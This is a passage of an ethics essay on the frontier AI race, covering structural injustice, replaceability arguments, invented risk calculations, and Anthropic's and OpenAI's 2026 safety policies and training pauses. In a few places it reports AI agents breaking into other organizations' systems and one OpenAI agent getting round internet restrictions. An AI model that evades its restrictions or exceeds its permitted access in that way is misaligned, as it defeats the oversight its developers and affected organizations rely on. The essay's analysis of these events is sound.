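Other harms are environmental. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, finds a disconnect between those who benefit from AI and those who bear its environmental harm. Most of the companies with the resources to build AI at scale are in high-income countries, and they have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation. Americans have begun to object to data centres near them, and held 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The protests show that many people are unhappy about the data centres, but they don't measure how much harm the data centres do.

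The evidence that these people suffer is stronger than the evidence for a future catastrophe, but their suffering is less closely connected to the race. A monopolist would also want cheap labour and minerals. Competition probably increases the demand for both, because several companies each train their own frontier models and build their own data centres in a hurry. But developers could all agree to test their models for longer and still pay data workers badly. The supply chain may well be unjust, and most of that injustice would probably continue after the race ended.

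Victims of misuse have a stronger case against the race, at least in principle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons among the dangers of frontier models. If a company cut its work on safeguards to keep up with a rival, and an attacker got past them, the victim could reasonably blame both the attacker and the race. But attackers can also misuse a model that its developer tested without rushing, so blaming the race for a particular attack would require evidence that the safeguards work the company cut would have stopped it.

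### Laboratories and researchers left out

Competition harms some researchers and smaller laboratories more directly, because its rules determine whose work counts. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that the contest for top benchmark scores involves four of Young's five "faces of oppression". They include the fifth, violence, only as an indirect effect, and they set aside domination, which they think would require a separate study of the industry's lobbying.

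Young describes exploitation as a process that transfers one group's energies to another's benefit. Branford and Kraft think benchmarks do this because researchers throughout the field work to improve the scores, while rich companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products and prestige. Marginalization means exclusion from useful participation. Achieving a leading score increasingly requires computing power and data that poorer institutions can't afford. Most popular language benchmarks also test only English, so people who work on less widely used languages get little recognition.

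Powerlessness means taking part without authority over the terms. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but few can get the field to adopt it, and the public has to trust scores it can't check. The last of the four, cultural imperialism, occurs when a dominant group's perspective passes for a neutral standard. Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 sets of test questions and found that several overrepresented men or Western places.

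Branford and Kraft don't think the field's good intentions excuse the leading companies. OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, a difficult math benchmark, and then used the results to advertise its o3 model. It had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that Meta's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable partly because critics have already described the harms.

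They are probably right that the leading companies could do much more, since publishing fairer or more varied scores would be easy for them. "Oppression" seems too strong a word for what happens to a well-paid engineer whose benchmark nobody adopts. It better fits what happens to data workers and to people whose languages the field neglects.

Part of the benchmark argument also applies to deploying models. The European Union's AI Act requires tests of accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, so a biased benchmark can help a biased model reach the market. In both benchmarking and deployment, well-meaning people follow ordinary norms, and a few companies have far more influence than the rest. But the benchmark contest mostly disadvantages people inside the field, while releasing an unsafe model endangers people outside it. A company also loses far more by delaying a release than by publishing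 fairer scores, so the benchmark argument doesn't show that companies could slow down.

The remedies can also conflict. Branford and Kraft want more groups to take part on their own terms, but in the economic model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors make a catastrophe more likely. Merging the leading companies might protect the public but exclude small laboratories even further. Governments could avoid some of this conflict by giving small laboratories a role in testing frontier models, which wouldn't add competitors.

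### When the racers share the danger

If a catastrophe would kill the developers and their families along with everyone else, the race may look like collective folly rather than one group wronging another. Rendall and colleagues themselves call it a race that all humanity could lose.

Frontier developers share the danger of the race, but they also choose how fast to go and would profit most from winning. They are like a bus driver who speeds to earn a bonus. He risks his own life, but he chose the speed and will get the money, while his passengers have no say and get no bonus. This imbalance fits Young's definition of structural injustice, which requires that other people gain power or resources while the victims are under threat.

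Maheshwari and Nyholm go further and argue that even equals can dominate each other. If two drunk drivers share a road, each has power over the other's life. OpenAI and Anthropic may be in a similar position. But on this view, ordinary motorists might dominate each other too, so it is safer to base the charge of injustice on the inequality between those who control the race and those who don't.

The objection is stronger against the charge of oppression. People outside the leading companies and governments have little in common and aren't a social group in the way that women or tenants are. Himmelreich and Lim think the basic theory extends easily to differences of economic power, which helps the charge somewhat. Still, "domination" is the better word for what the race does to the public, because it requires only that one side has lasting power over the other.

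### When the risk never becomes a harm

The race may wrong the people it endangers even if it ends without a catastrophe. Suppose a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire and you never find out. Most people would say that your friend wronged you anyway. They could say this even if, as some philosophers hold, imposing a risk is not in itself a harm.

Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss several explanations of why imposing a risk on people can wrong them. Aaron James says that people have an interest in controlling the risks they face. Rahul Kumar says that someone like a drunk driver violates the legitimate expectation that others will keep risks within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying death traps in their path, which leaves them fewer safe ways to go even if they never step in one. All three can hold that a risk wrongs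 people without showing that it harmed them.

These explanations could make too many ordinary activities unjust. Playing frisbee in a park, for example, puts strangers at a slight risk without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that this may give us a reason not to play, but think the benefits can outweigh it. This is sensible, but it means that the size of the risk and the benefits matter after all. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion could accept their whole argument and still find nothing unjust in the race. Amodei and Musk can't make that argument, because their own estimates of the risk are far higher.

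The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not involve domination. Ordinary driving meets both conditions fairly easily, because nearly everyone benefits from roads and the same public rules apply to every driver. The frontier race meets them less easily, because a few companies impose most of the risk and largely write their own safety rules.

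*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018) explores another possible test, on which it is wrong to impose a risk of irreparable harm. This would help distinguish frisbee from frontier AI, because a bruise heals and nobody can compensate people for extinction. But a strict version would forbid driving, which sometimes kills people. Irreparability seems more useful as a reason for extra caution than as grounds for a ban.

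### Cheaper AI and faster progress

Competition can also bring better models to more people at lower prices, and those people might reasonably object if developers slowed down. If AI speeds up the search for new medicines, delaying it could lead to deaths. The people a pause could harm have a claim too, and nobody asks for their consent to it.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without competition. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device, and within a decade it was standard medical practice.

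But benefits can also spread through sharing and cooperation. After the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Felstead also cites a European Union regulation under which joint research by competitors can bring consumers better products, faster launches and lower prices.

Who receives the benefits matters too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They treat this as separate from having a say in how the technology is governed, so cheap models wouldn't settle the question of consent. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and two billion people have no internet access. These people may face the full risk of a catastrophe long before they see much benefit. Faster progress gives developers a real reason to continue, but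 it would be a better justification to these people if there were a plan to share the gains with them.

### What the developers foresaw

For an injustice to be avoidable in McKeown's sense, people must be able to foresee it. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead). It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A year later, Askell and two colleagues at OpenAI explained how a race could lead companies to neglect safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation competition law allows.

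The warnings became more urgent in 2026. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company said AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In late July, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, which acknowledged that competition makes it difficult for any one company or country to slow down. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

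The injustice was foreseeable even if nobody predicted the particular break-ins of 2026, just as landlords can foresee that some tenants will lose their homes without knowing which ones. Developers knew that a race could leave too little time for safety. They foresaw only that a catastrophe might happen, but by 2018 or 2019 they had good reason to expect that people would live with a serious danger they had never accepted, and several developers now say that this danger exists. Treating life under that danger as the unjust outcome, rather than the catastrophe itself, fits the charge of domination better, because domination doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens.

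Müller and Spielkamp doubt that such warnings are disinterested. They think a focus on distant dangers lets companies appear responsible without threatening their profits or making them accountable for present harms. That may be true of some warnings, but a company that has published one can't later claim it didn't know of the danger, and saying it didn't mean the warning would be a strange defence.

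In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead stressed the importance of accelerating American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. But Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, so the company had been warned from within. Foreseeability depends on what a company could reasonably have known, not just on what its leaders chose to believe. A developer that kept racing after these warnings therefore cannot use ignorance as a defence.

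## Is a developer excused because others would build the technology anyway?

Developers can also admit that the technology is dangerous but argue that somebody else would build it if they stopped. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that this belief is one reason the companies carry on, along with the wish to make a lot of money. He thinks the chief executives are genuinely frightened of what they are building but mistakenly believe that nobody can stop the race.

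### The argument in its company and national forms

In its company form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Other developers will go on building the dangerous technology whatever this one does.
2. If this developer stops, a less careful one will take the lead.
3. A less careful leader is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. This developer can only stop or stay near the front.
5. It ought to do whichever makes a catastrophe less likely.
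6. It may therefore stay near the front.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a version of this argument, warning that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The least careful developer can't use the argument, because it has no less careful rival to point to, though no company has said it is the least careful.

In the national form of this argument, the United States replaces the developer and China replaces the less careful rival. The fear is also partly different, since an authoritarian government might use the technology to dominate other countries even if the technology worked perfectly. A single American company can't simply use this argument for itself, because if Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese developers. The national form is an argument against a law or agreement that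 would slow all American developers at once. It would be much weaker if China slowed down too, which the two governments have begun to discuss.

### Changing nothing and making things worse

People who make this argument often conflate the claims that stopping would change nothing, that stopping would make things worse, and that the developer may therefore take part. A company can't consistently hold the first two, because if stopping would change nothing, the company isn't holding back a less careful rival.

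*What We Together Do*, a rough draft by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1988), illustrates the difference with a landscape on which higher ground means a better outcome. Two people can reach the summit only by moving together. If they start in a flat valley, a person who moves alone gets no higher but does no harm. If they start on a lower peak, a person who moves alone goes downhill and makes things worse.

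Parfit considers cases in which two people could bring about a better outcome together, but either one acting alone would change nothing. He thinks each should act, since trying can't hurt and the other person might do the same. "My stopping would change nothing" is therefore a poor reason for a developer to continue. Parfit adds that if the person who acts alone loses even a little by it, acting alone makes the outcome worse. An AI company would lose a great deal by stopping, but most of that loss would fall on its owners and staff. To justify continuing, the company would have to argue that their loss outweighs the chance that others would follow its example.

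The excuse that others would build the technology anyway is much stronger if developers would do better by all stopping together, but one stopping alone would do harm. Each developer then needs to know what the others will do before it stops. The stag hunt in game theory is similar, since hunters do best by pursuing the stag together, but one who pursues it alone catches nothing.

Even then, the developer isn't necessarily justified in taking part. If two gangs are planning to murder someone, a third can't justify joining in by saying that its attempt is slightly less likely to succeed. Supporters of the careful developer might instead compare it to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. This comparison is fairer, because the developer is trying to prevent the catastrophe. But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and the people exposed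 to the AI race have never given theirs.

### When someone else would have done the harm

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job in chemical weapons research. He thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but knows that another applicant will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, so people could defend almost any wrong in the same way.

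Glover takes the excuse seriously, because he thinks consequences decide what people ought to do. But he argues that when a scientist is offered a job in weapons research, refusing it usually has consequences the scientist has overlooked. He could do something useful instead, which the next applicant might not have done. A refusal on principle also lowers the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. This effect would be tiny for an unknown scientist with a family to feed, and Glover accepts that such a person might be right to take the job. It could be very large for someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

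A frontier developer is much more like Russell. If OpenAI closed its laboratory and said the technology was too dangerous to build, governments, investors and its rivals' engineers would take notice. Their response is hard to predict, but a company that ignores it has not properly compared staying in the race with stopping.

Replacement can also be slower than the excuse suggests. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used to tell people to consider who would do a job if they didn't. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, gives this less weight, because a skilled job that someone turns down often goes unfilled. Few organizations can train a frontier model, so if one left the field, the others might not make up all of its work. But they could hire its engineers and rent the chips it had been renting.

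*Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on Glover, explains another mistake, which Glover calls a size illusion. People correctly think that their donation won't end a famine, then wrongly conclude that it won't help anybody. Similarly, one developer's safeguards won't make the whole industry safe, but they may stop a particular attack.

Parfit considers a case in which the harm would happen anyway. Two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning that it would still have occurred if either man had acted differently. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that each man acts wrongly because together they kill him. In the 1988 draft he withdraws this and says that blame depends on what each man intended and tried to do. If neither knew about the other, both are attempted murderers. If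 they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because the death was not yet overdetermined at that stage.

Any one AI developer may be replaceable now, but that wasn't always the case. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they were worried about Google's lead, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Each new company made it a little more likely that others would enter the race or speed up. A developer that helped create this situation can't cite it as if it had played no part, even if it has no better option today.

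Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which one person does something that will kill the victim and a second person shoots the victim dead a few minutes before it takes effect. The second person causes the death, although the victim would have died anyway. Petersson distinguishes causing a harm from making a difference to whether it occurs, and he argues that an act can be wrong because it tends to cause harm, even if the harm would have occurred without it. On this view, a developer whose model led to a disaster would have helped cause it, even if a rival would have caused a similar one six months later.

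The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further, arguing that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Levine, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*). An airman who helped to bomb Dresden may not have changed the number of deaths, but he is connected to them in a way that someone who stayed at home in Iowa isn't. He owes at least regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany.

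Kutz's principle applies better to an engineer within a company than to rival companies, because the airmen were carrying out a common plan and rival developers have none. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would avoid this problem by making knowing participation enough for blame, whether or not it helps cause the harm. That would cover the developers, who know they are in a race, but it might also cover every customer who has read about the race, which seems too many people to blame.

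The legal philosopher John Gardner argues that accomplices do make a difference, through the people they help. This describes frontier developers rather well. When OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, it made a difference through every company that then built one.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to leave the race, and cares only about the chance of a catastrophe. If it leaves, the chance is 10 per cent. If it stays and wins, its greater care lowers the chance to 8 per cent. But its presence also makes the others hurry, so if it stays and a rival wins, the chance is 12 per cent.

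If the developer stays and has a chance *p* of winning, the overall risk is 8*p* + 12(1 − *p*) per cent, or 12 − 4*p*. When *p* is one half, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as if the developer left. A developer with a smaller chance of winning makes a catastrophe more likely by staying. In a race between five equally matched developers, each would have a 20 per cent chance of winning, and this developer would raise the risk to 11.2 per cent by staying, even though it is the most careful of the five.

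The result is very sensitive to the figures. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rivals hurry less, so their risk is 11% | 33% |
| Rivals don't hurry at all, so their risk is 10% | Any chance is enough |
| The developer is less careful than it thinks, and its own risk is 9.5% | 80% |
| Its departure makes the others more cautious, and the risk if it leaves is 9% | 75% |
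| Its departure removes a restraint on the others, and the risk if it leaves is 11% | 25% |

People disagree about all of these inputs. A company's estimate of its own carefulness is probably the least trustworthy, since both OpenAI and Anthropic presented themselves as careful before their models broke into other organizations' systems. Nobody has measured how much one developer's presence speeds up the others. The chance of winning is awkward for the companies because a developer may want investors to think it will probably win and regulators to think it is only one of many.

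The example is too simple. It assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It also leaves out the benefits of AI and any reason besides safety to care who wins. Including these would make the calculation harder, but a company would still need to do it.

A company can't defend itself just by saying it sincerely believed in favourable figures. Parfit distinguishes the act that would turn out best from the act a person ought to choose on the evidence, and adds that unreasonable beliefs can't justify anything. A developer that stays in the race should therefore be able to show where its figures came from, preferably to someone with no financial stake in it.

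### How much time would a pause buy?

The argument also depends on how quickly others would catch up. Several groups have measured this for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put them an average of four months behind the best closed models in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten in earlier tests.

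The most recent estimate of how far open models lag is the shortest. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to the engineer Sebastian Raschka's figures in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Most of the open models Raschka examined were two to six months behind when they came out.

Benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. The earlier comparison *How far behind are open models?* found them four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six, partly because it does better on benchmarks than in practice. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months. But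 Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that this figure assumes access to models on rented servers, and that Mozilla's own set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialized chips.

The gap also depends on the ability. In May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His cyber estimate still roughly fits the later measurements by Epoch AI and AISI, which are near the bottom of his range. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber when it came out, was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Overall, the gap seems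 to be roughly three to seven months, with the longer figures applying to cyber.

These figures are more relevant to the national form of the argument than to the company form. If all the American developers paused together, Chinese developers would take roughly three to seven months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. If only one American developer paused, the others would carry on, and they are rarely more than a few months apart. A unilateral pause, meaning a halt by one developer without any assurance that others will halt, might delay the next dangerous capability by only a few weeks, or not at all if that developer wasn't in the lead. So the companies are largely right that none of them can delay dangerous capabilities for long by pausing alone, unless its example leads the others to pause too.

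But a lag measures how quickly a follower can match what a leader has already done. Followers know which methods worked, and some train their models on answers from the leader's models. Zvi thinks this kind of training was clearly part of how Moonshot built Kimi K3, though far from all of it. If the leader paused and a follower caught up, the follower would have to make further advances on its own and would probably slow down. A leader that paused for a long time may therefore lose less ground than the lag suggests.

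A developer gives up even less by pausing briefly. A company three months ahead of its closest competitor could spend six weeks on safety and still be ahead. If a company says it can't stop permanently, that doesn't explain why it can't pause for six weeks.

### Does the argument make itself true?

If the race is a stag hunt, two developers may both continue building only because each expects the other to, and each can then cite the other's work as proof that its expectation was right. The premise that someone else will build the technology is true partly because so many people have accepted it.

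Glover calls this kind of process a spiral. For example, when people lose confidence in a currency, they buy less of it, which reduces confidence further. One person's contribution to a spiral may be too small to notice, but Glover thinks it should still count as a share of the whole. He imagines a village where 100 bandits could each steal one villager's bowl of 100 beans. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and claims to have done no noticeable harm to anyone, but the villagers still lose their lunch. By the same reasoning, each of five leading developers accounts for a substantial share of the pressure they create together.

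A self-fulfilling belief can still be true, however. Glover warns against acting as if everyone else would do the right thing. A country that disarms alone in a nuclear standoff may be destroyed. Once a spiral is under way, a developer that predicts its rivals will continue is probably correct, and it can't safely ignore the prediction just because it is self-fulfilling. But because the belief helps keep the race going, developers shouldn't strengthen it, as an executive does by telling governments that nobody can stop the race.

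The excuse that others would build the technology anyway is weaker for the leading developer. A company in fifth place can truthfully say that what it is about to build already exists, whereas the leader can only say that somebody would have built something similar a few months later. Those months could matter a great deal if safety researchers need them.

The best reply is that a careful leader can do good that no outsider could. It can show that a safety measure is practical, and legislators will listen to a company that knows what the newest models can do. Some evidence supports this. Within a year of Anthropic's first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. Amodei's appeals for a law would get much less attention if he didn't run a frontier developer.

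In the invented example, a developer with a 20 per cent chance of winning has to use its influence to reduce the risk from a rival's victory from 12 per cent to below 10.5 per cent before staying is better than leaving. Copied policies might be enough if rivals followed them under pressure, but so far neither an agreement between the companies nor an act of Congress has made them binding.

As Glover noticed with his weapons scientist, someone who does the work while campaigning against it looks like a hypocrite to most people, however good the reasons are. A company that seeks influence from inside the race can easily look the same way, as David Sacks's charge that Amodei wants regulatory capture shows. The company may also never leave, because it can always hope to have more influence next year. It should therefore say in advance what would persuade it that the strategy had failed.

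### What the developers could do together

None of this settles what the developers owe as a group. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible for failing to act. She imagined strangers in a subway carriage who could together stop an assault that none of them could stop alone. Held argued that they could be responsible for not acting if it was obvious what they should do, and for not organizing themselves to decide if it wasn't.

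Holly Lawford-Smith thinks it is a mistake to assign obligations to an uncoordinated group, because no group agent exists to carry them out. The obligations have to belong to its members. Stephanie Collins takes a similar view and suggests that each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act, for example by calling out to the other passengers and responding when somebody else does.

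Developers are much closer to an organized group than the passengers are, since the heads of five of them have signed an accord together. On either Held's view or Collins's, a developer fails in its duty if it never proposes a joint standard or ignores one that a rival proposes, and the replaceability argument doesn't excuse that failure.

Parfit thinks that even selfish people stuck on a lower peak can often get off it, because they would all prefer the summit and each can see that it's the obvious place to meet. Coordinating is harder when several places are equally good. In another of his examples, two rescuers who can't communicate will save ten lives if they both choose B or both choose C, nine if they both choose A, and none if their choices differ. They should choose A, because it is the only option that stands out.

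Developers can communicate, though competition law limits what they may agree to. But their safety policies use different tests and thresholds, and each company presumably prefers its own. Parfit's example suggests that they might do better with a simple rule that everyone can recognize, such as a fixed minimum period of testing before release, even if experts could design a better one. Compliance with a simple rule would also be easier to check.

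### What the argument excuses

The argument that others would build the technology anyway can excuse a developer for not stopping permanently while others continue. But the developer needs good evidence that it is safer than whoever would replace it, and that it isn't speeding up its rivals enough to cancel out the benefit. It also needs a realistic chance of winning the race, or enough influence to make the winner more careful. A leading company with a strong safety record might meet these conditions, but a company well behind the leaders, with a poor record and no influence on the others, almost certainly doesn't.

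Even a developer that meets these conditions has a reason only to stay near the front, not to widen its lead. The argument also doesn't excuse carelessness. A developer that fails to check a test environment before running dangerous agents in it can't defend itself by saying a rival would have done the same. It also has no excuse for opposing a common rule, since a rule that binds its rivals removes the danger it says it is guarding against.

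Even if others would build the technology anyway, a developer's clearest remaining duty is to offer competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to take a safety measure if rival developers take it too. Such a promise avoids the problem of Parfit's lower peak, where changing course alone makes the outcome worse even though changing together would improve it. If the others refuse, the developer loses almost nothing, so fear of being the only one to slow down is no reason not to offer. Anthropic has already adopted a few commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

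If each of two developers promises to act only after the other has acted, neither will act. They should instead promise to act together on a set date once both have signed. A condition that requires every developer in the world to join would give the least careful one a veto, so it would be better to name only the rivals whose participation is necessary. Each developer also has to let the others, or an inspector they trust, check that it has kept its word.

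In the invented example with five equal developers, suppose that a full agreement would cut the risk to 6 per cent. Staying in the race and offering such an agreement would be better than leaving if the offer had more than about a 23 per cent chance of success. If the chance were lower, a developer that stayed should still make the offer, but the offer alone wouldn't justify staying.

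## How much freedom to slow down have the leading developers had?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That promise applied whatever competitors did, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with commitments that depend on them. Later that year, OpenAI stopped some of its training twice without waiting for anyone else. These actions are better evidence of the two companies' freedom to slow down than their statements about competition.

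### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help people make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about what future models could do.

Over the next two years Anthropic loosened some smaller rules. In October 2024 it raised the time limit between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security needn't protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. Other revisions added capability thresholds and internal oversight, and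 the promise to pause remained in place throughout.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the requirement that Anthropic reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list alone because of a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still contains that concession.

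So Anthropic gave up the promise because of a situation that it said did not exist. Doing this early has some merit, because a company that waited until a pause was due and then rewrote the rule would look much worse, and nobody could rely on its other rules afterwards.

In a post defending the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND says that the level of security needed to stop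 the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that Anthropic may be unable to meet a standard, which doesn't mean it is unable to stop. The original promise covered this case, since it said what the company would do if it couldn't build the protections in time. If the protections were out of reach, the promise would soon have applied, and Anthropic chose not to be bound by it. The company also concedes that it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", so the promise hadn't yet proved too burdensome to keep when Anthropic withdrew it.

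Pausing until someone develops a level of security that is not yet possible amounts to leaving the race, and a developer can have good reasons not to do that while others continue. But Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, whenever it missed a standard. That would have limited its losses and given safety researchers some time.

### What the policies say about rivals

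Appendix A of the policy contains the three commitments Anthropic adopted instead. Two of them cover only "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
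| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

These terms do not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or will not show what it is doing. With its rivals so close behind, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first commitment requires. The second depends on strong evidence about every close competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as a revision in April 2026 made explicit. The policy now says the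 company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but rivals cannot rely much on a promise to consider it.

Anthropic promises to do more if its rivals are careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, instead sets requirements that apply by default, which the company reserves the right to relax. It said it might "adjust" them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*.

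If a third company releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. Anthropic's second commitment also lapses, because not every competitor has contained the risk. One careless developer can therefore loosen the rules at two others, even if neither wanted that. The players in the race experiment similarly copied unsafe rivals.

Developers can also raise standards by copying each other. When Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish unfavourable findings, but it can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.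 Zvi welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of the access Altman promised. Even so, evaluators like these could eventually provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's second commitment requires.

### When developers stopped

Several frontier projects stopped for a time in 2026, and Anthropic postponed the start of the last one in the table from November to January 2027.

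| What stopped or started late | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | American export controls | Several weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models intended for release | The July break-ins, and signs that its Astra model was a serious hacking risk | Two weeks |
| All training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September | Until 1 October |
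| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | The company's wish to improve security and the model's behaviour | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced the pause on August 18. It cited the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as well as early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At that level, the framework requires safeguards while the model is still in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI was therefore partly following a rule it had written in advance.

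More work stopped than the two-week figure suggests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company made the announcement, and that many Astra projects were waiting for more secure systems. But other research and work on customer products continued.

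Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this was a reversal, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems, so a clean record can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or been less willing to stop.

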